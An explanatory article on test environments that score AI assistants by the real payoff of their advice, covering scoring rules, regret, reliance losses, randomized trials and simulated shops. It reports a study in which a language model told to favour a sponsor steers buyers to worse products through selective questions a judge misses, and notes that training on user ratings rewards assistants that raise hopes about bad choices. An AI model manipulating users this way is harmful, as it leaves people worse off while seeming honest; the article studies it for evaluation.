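# Building test environments where the payoff of an assistant's advice can be checked

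## What does it mean for an assistant's advice to pay off?

AI assistants are chatbots built on large language models, programs that learn to write replies from very large amounts of text. People ask them which phone to buy, whether a rash needs a doctor and how to get out of debt. Most tests of these assistants score the reply, but a smaller group scores what happens to the person who acts on it. In these tests, a person, or a program playing one, talks to the assistant, makes a decision and gets a score for how the decision turned out. Researchers build such test environments because advice can sound good and please the person who asked but still leave them no better off.

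Suppose a student who edits video needs a laptop with at least 32 gigabytes of memory and doesn't want to overpay. A shop has three laptops. She can see their prices but not their specifications, while the shop's chatbot can see both. She asks the chatbot about them, then buys one or leaves. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) simulates a similar shop. Each laptop has a price and eight attributes, including memory, battery life, weight and the number of USB-C ports. The chatbot can see the full table, but the buyer can learn what is in it only by asking.

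Under their scoring rule, buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product that fails the buyer's requirement scores −1. Buying one that meets the requirement scores the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. So if the cheapest laptop with 32 gigabytes costs $1,000 and the student buys a suitable one for $1,250, she scores 0.8. If she buys a $900 laptop with 16 gigabytes, she scores −1, even if she likes it.

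The shop case illustrates most of the field's terms. The *assistant* is the AI system whose advice is under test. The *user* is the person, or the program standing in for a person, who receives the advice and makes or approves the decision. The *payoff* is the scored result of that decision, in money, points, accuracy or some other stated unit. The *hidden state* is the facts that determine the payoff and that the user, the assistant or both cannot see during the test. In the shop it is split, since the student cannot see the memory sizes and the chatbot cannot see what she needs until she tells it. Lin, Tomlin and colleagues (2023) built the tasks in *Decision-Oriented Dialogue for Human-AI Collaboration* around this kind of split. In one task, the assistant has a database of places to visit in a city, the user has the preferences, and they have to talk to arrive at a good itinerary.

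*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) defines a decision problem by an uncertain state θ, a signal that carries some information about θ, a set of possible actions, and a scoring rule S(a, θ) that assigns a number to each pair of action and state. For the student, θ is what the three laptops are really like, the signal is what the chatbot tells her, the actions are buying one of the three laptops or walking out, and S is the shop's rule. The paper also requires that researchers give a participant enough information to work out the best action in principle, including how they will score her, before they fault her decision. If nobody told the student that overpaying loses points, an expensive purchase is not evidence of bad judgment, because she may have been solving a different problem.

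A user can get a good payoff without benefiting from the advice. The student, for example, might have picked the same laptop from the price list alone. Researchers therefore compare her payoff with an *unaided baseline*, the payoff that comparable users reach without the assistant, and call the average difference the *benefit of advice*. A separate measure, *regret*, is the gap between the payoff she reached and the best one available. Advice can be true, relevant and new to her and still have no benefit in this sense. If the chatbot teaches her which laptops charge fast but she buys the one she was going to buy anyway, her payoff is unchanged. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) notes more generally that a signal can shift a person's beliefs but have no instrumental value in a particular decision.

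### From advice to payoff

The student's payoff depends on four steps. She describes her problem, the assistant advises her, she interprets the advice and follows or ignores it, and her purchase turns out well or badly. Any one of these steps can go wrong even when the other three don't.

She may ask for "something good for video" without saying that she needs 32 gigabytes of memory. The chatbot recommends a 16-gigabyte machine, which is sensible for that request, but she buys it and it can't handle her projects. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025), a collection of conversations in which people answered exam questions with a chatbot's help, describes the same failure. People often asked the chatbot a related but different question, sometimes leaving out a fact that a maths problem depended on. The user is not always solely at fault, since an assistant can ask for missing information.

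The advice itself may be wrong. The chatbot can report 32 gigabytes where the table lists 16, or it can describe all three machines correctly and still recommend the more expensive of two that would meet the user's needs.

The student may also fail to follow correct advice, because she misreads "expandable to 32" as "has 32" or because a friend recommends another brand. *Reliance* is how far a user's final decision follows the assistant's advice. More reliance is not always better, because when the chatbot is wrong, a student who misreads or ignores its advice can still get a good result.

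Finally, the laptop can die after a month even if everybody did the right thing. Hullman and colleagues use the example of an umbrella to separate the quality of a decision from its outcome. With invented numbers, say that carrying the umbrella loses 1 point, getting wet loses 5, and the forecast gives a 70% chance of rain. Leaving the umbrella at home then loses 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 points on average, so carrying it is the right decision, even though the person who left it at home does better on the three days in ten when it stays dry. Hullman and colleagues advise grading the participant against the best choice given what she could know, rather than by whether it rained.

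A payoff alone does not show where the assistant went wrong, because errors can cancel out and luck can affect the result. Some tests therefore record the steps as well as the outcome. *Hear2Act* (2026), a recommendation test in which the assistant must uncover the user's needs, counts how often a session ends on the best-fitting option and separately grades every recommendation along the way. It also counts the sessions that stop too early, on an option that was not the best.

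Diagnostic tests in medicine are a close parallel to an assistant's advice. If a blood test helps a patient, it does so by changing what the doctor does next. *Using patient management as a surrogate for patient health outcomes in diagnostic test evaluation* divides this process into three parts: the accuracy of the test, the change it makes to the patient's care, and the effectiveness of that care. In *Beyond Accuracy*, a review of tests for infectious diseases, Claeys, Prinzi and Timbrook (2025) object that such tests often come into use based on accuracy alone, and argue that nobody can fully evaluate a test without knowing how it affects patients. Nearly the same argument applies to AI advice, with the user in the doctor's place.

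### Four things an evaluator can measure

An evaluator could assess the shop's chatbot by its accuracy on a fixed set of questions, a judge's rating of the answer it gave the student, the student's satisfaction, or her payoff. The same chatbot can do well on the first three and still leave her with a laptop that cannot run her software.

**Accuracy on a fixed question set** is the cheapest of these measures to run and the easiest to repeat. A standard example is MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Chang and colleagues point out that evaluators typically give the model the full text of each question and often require a single letter in return. Nobody has to put a vague need into words, remember the relevant details, or decide whether to believe the answer. The score therefore covers only one of the four steps, under conditions that make that step easier. In *AI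 Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) accept that such solo tests are useful for screening basic ability, but argue that they measure something different from tests of a person and an AI working together. They add that current benchmarks mostly reward confident, definitive answers. The chatbot's most useful reply to the student may well be "How much memory do your projects need?", which would earn no credit on such a test.

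**A judge's rating** can cover open-ended advice, which a quiz cannot. The judge may be a human expert or, at larger scale, a second language model that applies a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. The judge usually has no information about the person who asked, though the same advice can affect people differently. Advice to buy a $1,400 laptop in instalments is harmless to a salaried editor but may be a serious mistake for somebody already behind on the rent. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) defines the safety of advice as its safety for an individual user "when acted upon", given that user's circumstances. Its language-model judge rated the same answers as safer when it had no description of a vulnerable user.

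Even a judge who has the whole file is rating a text and has to guess what the user will do with it. The rubric may also be flawed. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026), on medical tests, observes that evaluators treat a rubric as the truth by construction, although having a physician write it may guarantee that it is clinically correct but not that it measures what it should. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) lists the choice of judge, the rating procedure and ambiguous criteria as further sources of error when the judge is a language model.

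**The user's satisfaction** is a preference that the user reports herself. *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (Lee, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) sorts measures by whether they cover the process or the final output, take the user's view or an outsider's, and assess quality or preference. Satisfaction picks up things that an outsider would miss, such as a chatbot that was tiresome to deal with. But the student gives her rating before she has used the laptop, so the rating can't reflect how well the laptop turns out to suit her.

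Liang and colleagues base their argument on that gap in time. Her rating at the end of the conversation depends on how well she expects the laptop to serve her, and the chatbot has just influenced that expectation. They call the value she expects at that point her *foresight value*. They contrast it with a *hindsight value*, which is based on information from a source that the conversation could not influence. A chatbot can raise her foresight value by steering her to a better laptop or by making her more hopeful about a bad one, and developers who train assistants on such ratings reward both.

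*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) is named for a related mismatch. The assistant that keeps to correct answers under pressure from the user is not necessarily the one that users rate highest. Asking the student again after a month would help, but her answer could reflect only what she had learned by then. She may never learn that a cheaper machine in the same shop would have met her needs.

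**The payoff** avoids these troubles because it scores what she ended up with, but it includes only what the designer put into the scoring rule. The shop's formula gives the same score whether the conversation took two minutes or forty, whereas Lin and colleagues include a penalty for every message in their objective. The formula also leaves out whether she learned anything about laptops or felt in control of the choice, both of which Kulveit and colleagues would have evaluators measure. There is a good case for collecting satisfaction alongside the payoff, as *SimulatorArena* (2025) does when it separates how a conversation feels from how well the user's task got done, but a much weaker one for using satisfaction instead of the payoff.

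### Where a checkable payoff comes from

The payoff of advice can only be checked against a fact. The test designer can set that fact, later events can establish it, or experts can agree on it.

In the simulated shop, **the designer decides what counts as a good choice**. The buyer gets a requirement and the table records which products meet it, so the payoff can be calculated. Games work the same way, with the rules in place of the table. When the participants are real people, experimenters can assign each of them a preference and pay them according to how well their choices satisfy it, a technique economists call *induced value*. Because the best choice is known in advance, every decision has an exact score. Lin and colleagues, for example, can place an itinerary on a scale from the worst possible plan to the best. The drawback is that participants act on wishes that are not theirs. A student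 who reads on a card that she wants 32 gigabytes doesn't have to work out what she wants, and in an ordinary purchase an assistant might do most of its good or harm at that stage.

Forecasts and follow-up studies **use real outcomes** to check advice. Hullman and colleagues use the example of a traveller who decides whether to book a flight that may run late. When she chooses, nobody knows whether it will be late, but researchers can check afterwards. No designer has to invent a preference or a right answer. However, researchers have to wait, and they need many cases before luck averages out. Follow-up studies also need a comparison group who chose without the assistant, because six months on, the student can report how her laptop performed, but not how the two she left in the shop would have performed. Forecasts don't have this problem, because researchers can use one outcome to score every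 forecast of the event, including those that nobody acted on.

For much advice on health, money or personal trouble, neither route is practical, so **experts agree on the right answer** in advance. They write a scripted case, such as a patient with a given set of symptoms, and decide whether the patient should call an ambulance, make an appointment or rest in bed. The user talks to the assistant, chooses a course of action, and is scored on whether it matches the experts' choice. This gives an immediate result and puts no patient at risk. But the payoff it measures is agreement with the panel, so the score is unreliable where the panel is wrong or competent doctors would differ.

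All of these designs need a user, and people are slow and expensive to recruit. Researchers can instead use *simulated users*, language models that play the user's part in the conversation. Balog and Zhai (2025), in *User Simulation in the Era of Generative AI*, say simulated users are appealing because fixed test sets are not interactive, studies with people are expensive and hard to reproduce, and trials on a live product give the researcher little control. *τ-bench* (2024), an early example, had a language model play the customer and then checked the company's database for the right changes. Kulveit and colleagues would reserve simulated users for rapid screening and early design work, and test with real participants before a system goes into use.

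## How is the benefit of advice calculated?

Suppose a study asks people a series of two-option questions and pays $10 for each correct answer. Without help, participants get 50% right and earn $5 per question on average. With an AI assistant, they get 60% right and earn $6. The assistant gets 80% right answering the same questions alone, which would earn $8. So the assistant's advice raised participants' earnings by $1 per question, but they would have earned $2 more by copying its answer every time.

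To see both facts, a study has to measure or calculate four average payoffs.

| Symbol | Average payoff | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| U | User alone (the unaided baseline) | $5 |
| W | User with the assistant | $6 |
| A | Assistant alone | $8 |
| M | Best achievable | $10 |

The main measures follow by subtraction and division:

- Benefit of advice = W − U = $1
- Regret = M − W = $4
- Captured share = (W − U) / (M − U) = $1 / $5 = one fifth

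The denominator of that last fraction, M − U, is the attainable gain, the most that any advice could have added. Dividing by it makes tasks of different difficulty comparable. A benefit of $1 is modest when users could have gained $5, but it is nearly all of the attainable gain when they already earn $8.90 without help. The captured share is negative if the advice made users worse off, and it becomes unreliable when U is very close to M.

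The assistant-alone payoff, A, appears in none of these formulas, and many studies leave it out. Without it, a reader can't tell whether the $1 was a good result or a wasted opportunity. A also needs a careful definition. In the laptop shop, an evaluator can give the chatbot the student's full requirement and record what it would buy. The gap between A and W then includes losses from information that wasn't conveyed in the conversation and from good advice the student ignored.

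### What is the best achievable payoff?

The $10 ceiling is what someone who can see the hidden state would achieve. That is a fair standard in the shop, because a perfect conversation would lead to the perfect purchase.

Measuring regret against somebody who knew the outcome in advance is too strict for forecasts. In the umbrella example, the best response to the forecast is to carry the umbrella every day, which loses 1 point a day. Somebody who knew the weather in advance would carry it only on the rainy days, seven in ten, and lose 0.7 points a day on average. Even a user who responds perfectly to the forecast therefore has a regret of 0.3 points a day, despite making no mistake.

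Researchers therefore also use a lower ceiling, the expected payoff of an ideal decision-maker who has only the information available to participants but draws the right conclusion from it. Nobody limited to the same information can do better on average. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) calls this ceiling the rational agent benchmark.

In the $10 example, this ceiling depends on how often the user and the assistant are wrong on the same questions. Out of 100 questions, both might be right on 45, only the assistant on 35, only the user on 5, and neither on 15. (These counts are invented, but they match the 50% and 80% above.) A user who always knew which answer to believe would get 85 right and earn an average of $8.50 per question. The attainable gain is then $3.50, so users captured 29% of it instead of 20%. If the user were never right when the assistant was wrong, the ceiling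 would drop to $8 and copying the assistant would be the best strategy.

Another reason a high score on a question set is a poor guide to an assistant's value as an adviser is that it doesn't measure how much the assistant adds to what the user already knows. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) argues that the relevant quantity is the joint value of what the AI and the human know, not the value of the AI's signal alone. An accurate assistant that only repeats what the user knows can add less than a weaker one that knows something different.

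### Relying too little, or on the wrong answers

Participants earned $6 when they could have earned $8.50. They may have followed the assistant too rarely or on the wrong questions. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to separate the losses from these two causes.

The method assumes that each participant answers alone, then sees the AI's recommendation, and then makes a final choice. Its reliance level is the probability that the final choice matches the AI's answer, counting only cases in which the participant's first answer differed from the AI's, because there is nothing to choose between when the two agree.

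In the 100 questions above, the user and the assistant disagree on 40, and the assistant is right on 35 of those. An ideal chooser would follow it on exactly those 35, a reliance level of 87.5%. Suppose participants followed it on only 14, of which it was right on 12, and kept their own correct answer on 3 others. They would then have 15 correct answers among the disagreements. Adding the 45 questions on which both were right gives the observed 60.

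Guo and colleagues then work out what an ideal chooser would score if it had to follow the assistant as often as the participants did, which was 14 times. It would do so on 14 questions where the assistant was right and keep the user's answer on the others, 5 of which are correct, for a total of 45 + 14 + 5 = 64. Participants fell 25 questions short of the ceiling of 85. They lost 21 by relying on the assistant too little (the *reliance loss*) and 4 by following it on the wrong questions (the *discrimination loss*).

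Another group could reach the same 60 with different losses. If its members followed the assistant on 20 questions, including all 5 on which it was wrong, the reliance loss would be 15 and the discrimination loss 10. Both groups earn $6 and get a benefit of $1, but this one has more to gain from learning to spot the assistant's mistakes.

In symbols, R is the ideal chooser's payoff, Rᵐ is its payoff when it is held to the participants' reliance level, B is the participants' actual payoff, and R∅ is the better of the user-alone and assistant-alone payoffs. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by Δ = R − R∅, the most that choosing well between the two could add to the better of them:

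- Reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) / Δ
- Discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) / Δ

The method was applied to data from three earlier experiments. In one, by Lai and Tan, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Always copying the AI would have produced better results than participants achieved with any form of assistance, and even an ideal decision-maker who had the AI's answers would have gained very little from also seeing the participants' own. The experiment was therefore poorly suited to finding a team that outperforms its members.

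In an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, participants answered law-school admission questions with an AI about as accurate as they were, and together they did better than either alone. Explanations of the AI's answers brought no further improvement, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations made people trust the AI too much. Guo and colleagues reanalyzed the experiment and found that participants did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but that this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from misjudging which of its answers to accept, so a general warning to trust the AI less would have addressed the smaller problem.

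In the third experiment, participants predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Those who made their own prediction before seeing the AI's had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss than those who saw the AI's prediction straight away.

The method suits a quiz better than a conversation because it needs two recorded answers and a choice between them. The student in the laptop shop may have no laptop in mind until she asks. Guo and colleagues note that the method may not suit numerical estimates either, since people can settle on a figure between their own and the AI's. The ideal payoff is also hard to estimate when every case is a different text. Guo and colleagues get an upper estimate by assuming the ideal chooser could have known every observed outcome, and a lower one by grouping similar cases.

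### When the other outcome stays hidden

Many real decisions reveal only the outcome of the option chosen. If a judge demands cash bail, a deposit that an arrested person must pay to go free before trial, nobody finds out what that person would have done if the judge had asked for no deposit, so researchers can't mark the decision right or wrong. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) shows how to measure the benefit of advice in such cases.

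Their approach uses *potential outcomes*, the results that a case would have under each possible decision, only one of which ever happens. The one that matters here is whether the person would commit a new crime if released without a deposit. A judge makes a false negative by releasing somebody who then does, and a false positive by demanding cash from somebody who would not have. The score for a way of deciding, where lower is better, is:

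Risk = share of false negatives + ℓ × share of false positives

The weight ℓ represents how bad an unnecessary cash bail is compared with a release that leads to a crime. When ℓ = 1, the risk is the proportion of wrong decisions.

Court records show the false negatives but not the false positives. A study can still measure how the AI's recommendation changes the false positive rate by randomly choosing the cases in which the judge sees it. People who would commit no crime then make up the same share of cases with and without the recommendation, apart from sampling error. The judge either releases each of them without a deposit or requires one, which is a false positive. So if judges release 60 such people per 100 cases without the recommendation and only 57 with it, the recommendation has caused three extra false positives per 100 cases, although nobody can tell which three people they were.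 The study can calculate this difference without knowing the false positive rate in either group.

The algorithm alone is harder to assess because it never made the decisions in the experiment. When it would have released someone the judge did not release, there is no outcome to check. Ben-Michael and colleagues can therefore give only a range for how the algorithm compares with the judge, and that range tends to be narrow when the two usually agree.

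They tested the method on a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, of the Public Safety Assessment, a formula that scores an arrested person's risk from age and criminal history. The judge saw its recommendation in a randomly chosen subset of 1,891 first-arrest cases. Judges' decisions matched the recommendation about 5.6 percentage points more often when they saw it, but the proportion of wrong decisions did not change significantly.

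The algorithm alone would have imposed more unnecessary cash bail than the judges did. Judges deciding without it did better whenever an unnecessary bail counted at least 1.78 times as much as a release that led to a crime. At the lower weights Ben-Michael and colleagues tried, the data did not show which was better. Llama 3, a language model much weaker than current ones, was also harsher than the judges when given the same information. Ben-Michael and colleagues had only interim data, from about 40% of the trial's cases, and present the results as an illustration of the method.

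### Offering an assistant and using one

The difference W − U is a reliable measure of the benefit of advice only if the two averages come from similar groups of people. People who choose to use an assistant may already be younger, keener or better informed than those who don't. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that voluntary adoption causes severe selection bias and recommends assigning access at random. It also recommends giving the group without the assistant the same screen with the AI features switched off, so that the effect of a better layout isn't counted as a benefit of the advice.

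Researchers can assign access to an assistant, but they can't make people use it. In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a month-long trial across more than 10,000 outpatient visits at a large public hospital in China. They gave randomly chosen patients access to a chatbot before their appointment. Only 17% of those patients used it, and use was more likely among patients who were younger, male, employed or visiting for the first time. The offer lowered the chance of leaving with a prescription from 87% by 4.6 percentage points.

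That figure averages over everyone who was offered the chatbot, including the 83% who ignored the offer. If the offer changed nothing for them, the whole difference comes from the 17% who used the chatbot, and the effect of using it is about 4.6 / 0.17 = 27 percentage points. This estimate applies only to patients who take up such an offer, since those who ignored it might have responded differently to the chatbot. It also doesn't measure the payoff, because Chen and colleagues could not tell whether the missing prescriptions were unnecessary or useful.

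Which effect matters depends on the decision. A hospital deciding whether to provide a chatbot needs to know the effect of the offer, because many patients will ignore the chatbot there too. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) makes the same point about universities, which can permit students to use AI but can't force them. A patient who has already decided to ask a chatbot cares more about the effect of use.

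Researchers should define "use" before they see the results, because counting somebody who tried the assistant once in six months as a user can greatly change the estimate. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), where the assistant was part of the task page and came with a tutorial, 84% of people with access used it. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), over 90% of workers with access to Microsoft's Copilot assistant tried it at least once, but many did not use it regularly.

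People without access to the assistant can also open another chatbot in a new browser tab. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* flagged anyone in the comparison group who left the page and whose text then grew in jumps as large as those of people using the assistant. If the outside chatbot helps, any undetected cheating raises U and makes the benefit look smaller than it is. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers with experience of such trials, who also described this problem. The interviewees added that the company running the model may update it halfway through a trial, which rarely happens with drugs and makes W an average for two different assistants.

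### How many decisions does a study need?

A rise from 50% to 60% correct is easy to mistake for luck, and luck can easily hide it. The standard formula for the number of independent decisions in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. With p₁ = 0.5 and p₂ = 0.6, the formula gives 385 decisions per group. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a false-alarm limit of 0.5% for new claims, which raises the number to 653.

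Many studies are much smaller. The trials that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees ranged from under 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. If 110 people were split into two equal groups and each made one right-or-wrong decision, the study could reliably detect a rise in correct decisions from 50% to 75%, but not a rise from 50% to 60%.

Asking each person several questions reduces the number of people needed, but by less than it seems to, because one person's answers resemble each other. To account for this, statisticians multiply the required number of decisions by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of decisions per person and ρ is the correlation between one person's decisions. With ten decisions per person and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9, so each group needs 732 decisions instead of 385. That takes 74 people, compared with 385 if each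 person answers once. An analyst who treats the 740 answers as independent will be too confident in the result.

Low take-up increases the number of decisions needed to detect a benefit. If only 17% of people use the assistant and it raises their success rate from 50% to 60%, the average success rate among everyone offered it rises by just 1.7 percentage points. Detecting that increase takes about 13,600 independent decisions per group.

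### What do the combined experiments show?

Since single studies are often too small, researchers also pool them. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured each difference in Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23.

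The result depended heavily on whether the human or the AI was better alone. The combination fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better, and beat the human by 0.46 when the human was better. One experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe used the same design for different tasks. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which scored 73% alone. People identifying birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, which again scored 73% alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI. This explanation fits the results, but the experiments did not test it directly.

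Most of those experiments used older systems that classified images or predicted outcomes, and critics questioned how far the average applies. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the shortfall disappears when the analysis covers only studies from 2022 and 2023. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that the experiments gave people too little opportunity to find out when the AI was reliable. Users who never find out which answers were wrong cannot improve, so a one-off test may underrate what they would achieve after a month of feedback.

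*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), by the same team, repeats the review for generative AI, the kind behind today's chatbots. The team used AI agents to find and read the studies, and by October 26, 2026 had 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier review. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and again did worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.35. The shortfall drops to 0.20 without the outlying experiments. The margins of error of the old and new estimates overlap, so there is no good evidence that the shortfall has grown, but better models have not removed it.

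People gained more from AI in experiments where the person and the AI did separate parts of the task, and in experiments where the AI explained itself. In the 2024 review, explanations made no significant difference. Vaccaro and colleagues treat these patterns as ideas to test in new experiments, because studies that differ in one respect usually differ in others too. They also found that smaller experiments reported larger gains over people alone, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished.

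Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a score for the AI alone. The published figures for the rest don't show whether participants would have done better by copying the AI's answer.

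## How can a simulated purchase show whether a recommendation was good?

Only the student knows how much a heavy laptop would bother her, or how much she minds paying an extra $200, so an evaluator can't tell from her purchase whether the chatbot advised her well. One solution is to assign her a preference, as in induced-value experiments, and score her purchase against it. The other is to let her shop for herself and see what she would give up to keep what she chose, which reflects her own taste, but only roughly.

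### Paying people to want something

Vernon Smith set out the theory of induced value in *Experimental economics* (1976) and described its simplest use in *Relevance of Laboratory Experiments to Testing Resource Allocation Theory* (1980). The experimenter gives each buyer a private table of what the experimenter will pay for each unit of a made-up good. Suppose the experimenter will pay $5 for the first unit and $3 for the second, and the market price is $4. The buyer gains $1 on the first unit and would lose $1 on the second, so the best choice is to buy exactly one. The experimenter can work this out without knowing the buyer's tastes, as long as the buyer prefers more money to less.

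Smith points out that people also want shares and banknotes for what the holder can claim in return, so this is less artificial than it may seem.

The payment has to depend on what the participant buys, since a flat fee gives her no reason to choose well. It also has to be large enough to justify the tedious work of comparing specifications. A participant who stops early because a better laptop would earn her only five cents more has not made a mistake. In his market experiments, Smith paid buyers and sellers a five-cent commission on each trade on top of their profit, partly to cover this kind of effort. He also recommends that participants know only their own payoffs, because people who can see what others earn may act out of envy or a sense of fairness.

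Some experimenters pay participants nothing and ask them to act as if the profits were real. Smith considers such experiments useful, but expects their results to depend more on the experimenter, the participants and the difficulty of the task than the results of paid experiments do. All tests with simulated users are unpaid, because nobody can pay a language model. The model playing the user has its assigned preference only as long as it follows its instructions.

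### Building a purchase with a known best choice

Lin and colleagues gave an early formal description of how to build such a test around a conversation. In their city-planning task, a computer starts with a catalogue of restaurants, parks and museums and gives each one random features, such as a price range or outdoor seating. It then creates a user by drawing a list of weights, θ, for ten features that the user likes or dislikes. The value of a site is the sum of its features, φ, each multiplied by its weight:

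Value = θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + … + θₖφₖ

If outdoor seating has a weight of +3 and high prices have a weight of −2, an expensive restaurant with a terrace is worth 3 − 2 = 1. The value of an itinerary is the total for its three sites minus a penalty for travel time, and the plan has to respect a budget. The computer then places the itinerary on a scale from 0 to 1:

Score = (chosen plan − worst plan) / (best plan − worst plan)

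For example, if the worst plan is worth −4, the best 11 and the chosen one 8, the score is 12 / 15 = 0.8.

The assistant can't see the weights, and the user sees them only in words, such as a strong or mild dislike, because people can't put exact numbers on their wishes. When the assistant proposes a plan, the user's screen shows how well it scores. Lin and colleagues included the score because people usually know how they feel about a plan when they see it, even if they couldn't have described what they wanted beforehand. But the test reveals little about users who misjudge a plan, since users don't have to judge it themselves.

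When two people did this task together, one playing the assistant, they averaged about 90% of the maximum score, so conversation can convey the necessary facts. GPT-3, an older model, scored lower than human assistants and needed longer conversations. It tended to ask general questions, such as whether the user had any other preferences, instead of questions that would narrow down the options.

### Value, fit and price

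*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler rule for a simulated market of restaurants and contractors. One language model shops for each customer and another answers for each business. The customers, menus and prices are synthetic.

One customer wants a plate of crispy flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The shopping model knows this, but has to find out which restaurants qualify and what they charge. The restaurants' models don't know what the customer wants until the shopping model contacts them. The payoff is:

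Utility = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the purchase includes everything the customer asked for and 0 otherwise. The value is twice the average price of the items. If flautas cost $11 on average, the value is $22, and three possible purchases would score as follows.

| Purchase | Fit | Price | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable and cheap | 1 | $9 | $22 − $9 = $13 |
| Suitable but expensive | 1 | $15 | $22 − $15 = $7 |
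| No live music | 0 | $8 | $0 − $8 = −$8 |

The cheapest meal has the worst score. Overpaying costs the customer $6 compared with the best purchase, while choosing the unsuitable restaurant costs $21. The ratio between these losses depends on the value assigned to the meal. Bansal, Hua and colleagues set it at twice the average price so that a purchase at the average price would benefit the customer and the restaurant equally. If the value were only 1.2 times the average price, or $13.20, the expensive meal would score −$1.80 and the customer would do better to buy nothing. The all-or-nothing fit is also a simplification, because a missing guitarist lowers the score as much as missing food.

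The team interpreted the total utility across all customers by comparing it with what simple rules would achieve. One rule picks at random among restaurants with the right dishes, and another picks the cheapest of them. A third also uses information about amenities and picks at random among the restaurants that meet every requirement. The upper limit is the total utility from choosing the cheapest restaurant that meets every requirement for each customer.

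With an ordinary search tool, the leading commercial models of the time beat the first two rules but not the third. When the search tool returned the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the upper limit. Much of the loss therefore came from failing to find the right businesses, not from the conversations with them.

Longer lists of search results made the outcomes worse. When the list grew from three results to a hundred, total utility fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning), and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. The models also accepted the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time. All of these models are more than a year old, so the figures are a poor guide to current models.

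Because the shopping model makes the purchase itself, this test measures only the assistant-alone payoff.

### Honest advice that leads to a bad purchase

An assistant can lead a buyer to the wrong product by asking about the wrong thing, without saying anything false. Li (2026) tested this in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, using synthetic products and buyers. A language model asks the buyer one question, and a separate recommender then picks a product without knowing which one is sponsored. In one example, the products are two pairs of headphones with features scored out of ten.

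| Headphones | Price | Comfort | Battery life | Third feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 103 | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| B | 114 | 10 | 6 | 4 |

Suppose the buyer's weights are 0.68 for the third feature, 0.22 for comfort and 0.10 for battery life. Her payoff from A is 0.68 × 0.9 + 0.22 × 0.4 + 0.10 × 0.6 = 0.760. Her payoff from B is 0.525 after a small deduction for its higher price, so A is better for her by 0.235.

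The assistant asks whether comfort or battery life matters more. She truthfully answers comfort, and the recommender picks B, which is much more comfortable. She loses 0.235 because the question left out the feature she cares about most, even though nobody lied to her.

A buyer with weights of 0.68 for comfort and 0.22 for the third feature would give the same answer, and B would be the right choice for her. The two conversations would be identical, so a judge reading them could not tell which buyer had received good advice, but Li can because he fixed the weights in advance.

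In 40 test cases, the recommender picked the sponsored product 40% of the time after a neutral question. That rose to 70% when the questioner was told to ask about the sponsor's strength and leave out its rival's. The buyer ended up worse off in 12 cases and better off in none, and the average payoff fell by 0.0547. Replacing the language model with a fixed statistical rule produced almost the same loss, which suggests the loss came from the question and not from how the recommender used the answer.

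A milder instruction, which mentioned that the platform would profit from one product but told the questioner to stay helpful, changed no choices. The experiment therefore shows that selective questioning can do harm, but gives no evidence that shopping assistants question selectively on their own. All 40 cases also follow the same pattern of two products with opposite strengths.

A language-model judge reviewed 20 of the conversations with slanted questions. It rated every recommendation as consistent with what the buyer had said, although five had a regret above 0.05. But it identified the missing feature when it separately rated how well the question covered the trade-off. An evaluator who relies on a judge should therefore have it assess the questions as well as the final answer.

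Asking more questions doesn't necessarily help. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) scores assistants on both their regret and the cost of their questions. In its product-search test, Grok 4.1 Fast had the highest interaction cost and still had high regret. Qwen 3.5 Flash kept its conversations short, but had higher regret than the best model, Llama 4 Maverick.

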